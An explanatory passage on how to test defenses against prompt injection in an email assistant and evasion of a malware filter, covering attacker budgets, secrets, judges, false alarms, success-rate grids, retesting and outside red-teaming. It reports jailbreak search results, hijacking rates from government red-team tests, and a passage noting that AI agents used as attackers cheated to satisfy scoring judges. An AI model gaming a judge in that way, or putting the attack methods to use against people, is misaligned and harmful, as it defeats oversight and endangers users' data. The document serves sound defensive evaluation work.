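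An attacker who emails strangers would rarely know what the recipients are about to ask their assistants, so the email company withholds the user's request from its testers. Withholding it may not weaken the attacks much, since attacks that CAISI's testers developed in a simulated office also worked in simulated banking, travel and Slack environments.

### Budgets and secrets

The email company needs separate budgets for the attacker's preparation and for the attack itself. It can limit how many emails its assistant reads, but it can't easily stop an attacker from practicing on a private account. It should count emails per customer, not per sender, because an attacker can use many addresses.

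The preparation budget includes expert work because skill can matter more than the number of attempts. *AI Security Leaderboard* combined known jailbreak techniques to look for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. With expert guidance, 500 combinations yielded 385 and 231 universal jailbreaks, respectively.

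AISI has measured effort in working time. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, and the time has since increased. Working time includes time spent thinking, which a query count leaves out, but it depends on who the testers are.

For each secret, the specification should state how the company replaces it and what an attacker could do with it in the meantime. The assistant's marker shows the model where an untrusted email begins and ends. The software generates a new marker for every email, so an old one is useless to an attacker. The company can replace leaked mailbox credentials within minutes, but until then a thief could read the mail. The detector's parameters should not be listed as secrets, because replacing them would mean training a new detector, which might take weeks. The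 strongest attacker in the test therefore gets a copy of them.

### The judge and the cost to users

If the scoring program checks outgoing mail only for exact copies of a stolen file, it will miss a summary or an encoded version. People should therefore reread some of the runs it scored as failures. Even if they find no missed successes in 300 of these runs, the program could still be missing them in up to about 1% of such runs, which is as large as the rate the company advertises.

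The test software needs checking too. CAISI ran its tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, and its staff spent several days improving it and fixing bugs in its scenarios. When AI agents carry out the attacks, people should also confirm the successes, because an agent might cheat and satisfy the judge without hijacking anything. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking abilities.

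*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* measures usefulness as the share of attacked tasks that the agent still completes for its user. An assistant that notices a planted instruction and then stops processing the inbox has blocked the attack, but it hasn't finished the user's task. Making the assistant stop work might even have been the attacker's goal.

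False alarms are a particular problem for email because ordinary messages often contain instructions. "Please send Maria the signed contract" could come from a colleague or a thief, so the harmless test emails should include many requests like this. If the detector wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless emails, a customer who receives 100 a day loses one every two days. Frequent approval requests are also a problem because a customer who sees thirty a day may stop reading them.

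### From 1% to a grid of results

The company's testers run 300 scenarios for each combination of attacker knowledge and budget. A scenario counts as a success if the attacker causes at least one of the listed harms.

| What the attacker knows and does | 1 email | 10 emails | 100 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the defenses and reuses published attacks | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Knows nothing about the defenses but practices on a private account | 4% | 14% | 31% |
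| Has a full copy of the defenses, without the secrets, and practices on a private account | 9% | 30% | 58% |

The advertised 1%, at the top left, is accurate but describes the weakest attacker sending a single email. It comes from three successes in 300 scenarios, so its 95% interval is about 0.3% to 2.9%. The interval for the 58% is about 52% to 63%. More scenarios would narrow both intervals but wouldn't bring the two figures closer together.

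In CAISI's tests, success rates varied widely with the attack used and the number of attempts allowed. The strongest existing attack hijacked the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent 11% of the time, while the strongest attack developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate test of five harmful tasks, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

The rows of the grid serve different purposes. *DefenseComposer* (2026), which studies how to combine defenses, runs the same fixed attacks against every combination to compare them on equal terms. It also tests attackers who adapt to the complete combination, including some who know which defenses it contains and the order they run in. For the email company, the top row is a quick way to compare two versions of its detector, but the bottom row is better evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

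A second table should break the results down by harm. Suppose that in most of the 58% of scenarios where the strongest attacker succeeds, the only harm is an unrequested message to the attacker. Phishing messages reach the customer's contacts in 21% of all scenarios, and a file or login code reaches an outsider in only 2%. The approval program then seems to stop most thefts even when the detector fails, which the advertised 1% doesn't show.

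When testers find no successful attack, they should report how much effort they put into the search. The *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gives a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one by the same method. Testers should also state what they excluded, so that readers know which dangers need another test. The *AI Security Leaderboard* states that it excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, states that its attacker can't alter the model's parameters, poison its training data or reach the software running it.

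### What changes for a malware filter

The specification for a malware filter needs the same fields, but many of the entries are different. An altered program must still do its damage, so the judge has to run each one on an isolated computer and count it as a failed attack if it no longer works.

Testers should alter real files instead of the features the filter calculates from them. Carlini and colleagues note that these features can be hard for an attacker to work out. Testers should also submit the files to the whole product, because some security products handle anything that matches a known attack separately, so it never reaches the machine-learning model. Testing the model alone would count some attacks as successful that the product would have stopped.

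If customers install the filter on their own computers, an attacker can buy a copy and test files against it without the company knowing. A query limit would then have no effect, and the company couldn't treat the filter's parameters as secret. An online service can hide more from an attacker. To learn whether the phishing detector studied by Apruzzese and colleagues had caught a page, an attacker had to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

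False alarms can do more harm in a file filter than in an email filter. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files would flag 200 on a computer with 200,000 of them, and removing the wrong one could stop the computer from working. The filter also needs frequent retesting. Apruzzese and colleagues note that machine-learning systems tend to get worse as the data changes, even without an attacker. The test files should therefore be newer than the training files.

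### Who should run the test

The designers should attack their own defense first, because they know it best. But people who have worked hard on a defense easily come to believe it works. Carlini and colleagues quote Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". AISI recommends having outsiders either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

Outside testers should receive everything that the strongest attacker in the specification would know. Government testers sometimes get more. In 2025, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. A model that rarely refuses lets testers see what the filters around it stop by themselves. Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI access at several stages of development.

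These accounts come from the companies themselves, which have reasons to praise a voluntary arrangement. A developer that didn't like the results could stop cooperating.

Testers shouldn't see every scenario in advance, or they may write attacks that work only on those scenarios. CAISI's testers developed their attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and measured the 81% on the others.

A public competition can add variety that a small team lacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, although some models were much more resistant than others. A company can't give a confidential design to hundreds of strangers, so a competition works best alongside a test by a few trusted people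 who have the design.

### When to retest and when to withdraw a claim

The email company should repeat its test whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the detector or the tools. It should also retest on a regular schedule, because attacks improve even if the product stays the same. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists new agent software and new ways around safeguards among the outside developments that can affect a model's capabilities. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

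The competition's results suggest another reason to retest. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way around. If the email assistant uses a relatively weak model, the company should retest the assistant when someone breaks a stronger model.

A single successful attack refutes a claim that no attack works, and the competition suggests that such a claim about an AI agent would soon be refuted. If the claim is about how often attacks succeed, the company has to decide in advance what result would refute it, because one success isn't enough. AISI argues that developers could make transparent decisions about releasing a model if they set thresholds for how well its safeguards must perform.

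For example, the company could claim that an attacker with a full copy of the defenses and 100 emails obtains a file or login code in fewer than 10% of scenarios. Its own result was 2%, with an interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%, so the 10% threshold leaves some room for the judge's mistakes and for better attacks. If another team kept to the same limits and succeeded in 45 of 300 scenarios, or 15%, the interval would be about 11% to 19%, and the company should withdraw the claim.

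The company should also withdraw the claim if it learns that the judge missed many successful attacks, that an attacker can extract a supposed secret, or that the product on sale differs from the one tested. An attack that uses a stolen password wouldn't refute the claim, because the specification excludes such attacks, but if they became common, the company should include them in its next test.

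### One shared threat model or one for each use

A shared threat model makes products easier to compare and stops companies from choosing an attacker that suits them. GovAI says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work. It recommends shared benchmarks, including false-alarm rates, for comparing companies.

A shared test can also work as a minimum requirement. The *AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimal standard based on jailbreaks that are already easy to obtain. According to the leaderboard, passing doesn't mean a model is secure, but failing shows that it lacks protections other developers already use. It estimates that random search would find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58, which a buyer can recognize as a problem without a detailed threat model.

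A threat model should fit the product because products can do different kinds of damage. A chatbot with no tools can't email anyone's files, and an email assistant may never receive a question about weapons. AgentDojo had scenarios for office work and banking, but CAISI had to add tasks for running malicious programs, stealing data in bulk and sending automated phishing messages. A company that relied on the original benchmark would have learned little about those dangers.

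Much of this dispute disappears if companies standardize some fields and tailor others to the product. Attack techniques often carry over between uses, as they did between CAISI's simulated environments, so evaluators can share a basic set of attacks. They can also agree on levels of attacker knowledge, numbers of attempts and how to report uncertainty. The assets, harms and entry points have to fit the product. All sellers of email assistants could then fill in the same grid, and a customer could compare their bottom rows. The comparison would still depend on how skilled each company's testers were, which is a good reason to have one outside team test all the products.

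### The worst case or the likely attacker

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, but they think companies can reasonably start with more common threats because testing is expensive. They suggest estimating how likely an attack is from what the attacker would gain and spend, then weighing that likelihood and the potential damage against the cost of a defense. They also see value in reporting weak attacks that fail, because companies are more likely to face them.

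Carlini and colleagues argue that the right evaluation depends on its purpose. A test of whether a spammer can fool a particular filter without direct access to its model differs greatly from a test of the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision. But they insist that even the spam test should assume the attacker knows how the defense works.

The email assistant's grid shows what a company risks by testing only for likely attackers. Suppose 95% of attackers reuse published attacks, 5% have a full copy of the defenses, and each attacker sends ten emails. The average success rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%, and the well-informed 5% cause almost half the successes. If someone then leaks the design along with an easy-to-use attack program, the well-informed share might rise to 30%. The average would become 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 30% = 10.4% without any change to the product.

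An estimate of who is likely to attack can therefore go out of date suddenly, and companies rarely have good data for making one. The worst-case figure also goes out of date as attackers improve, but it doesn't depend on guessing how many of them know the design. For harms that a company can't undo, such as the theft of a customer's files, the company should use the worst-case figure to decide whether the product is safe enough to sell. The estimate of likely attackers is more useful for choosing which of several minor weaknesses to fix first.
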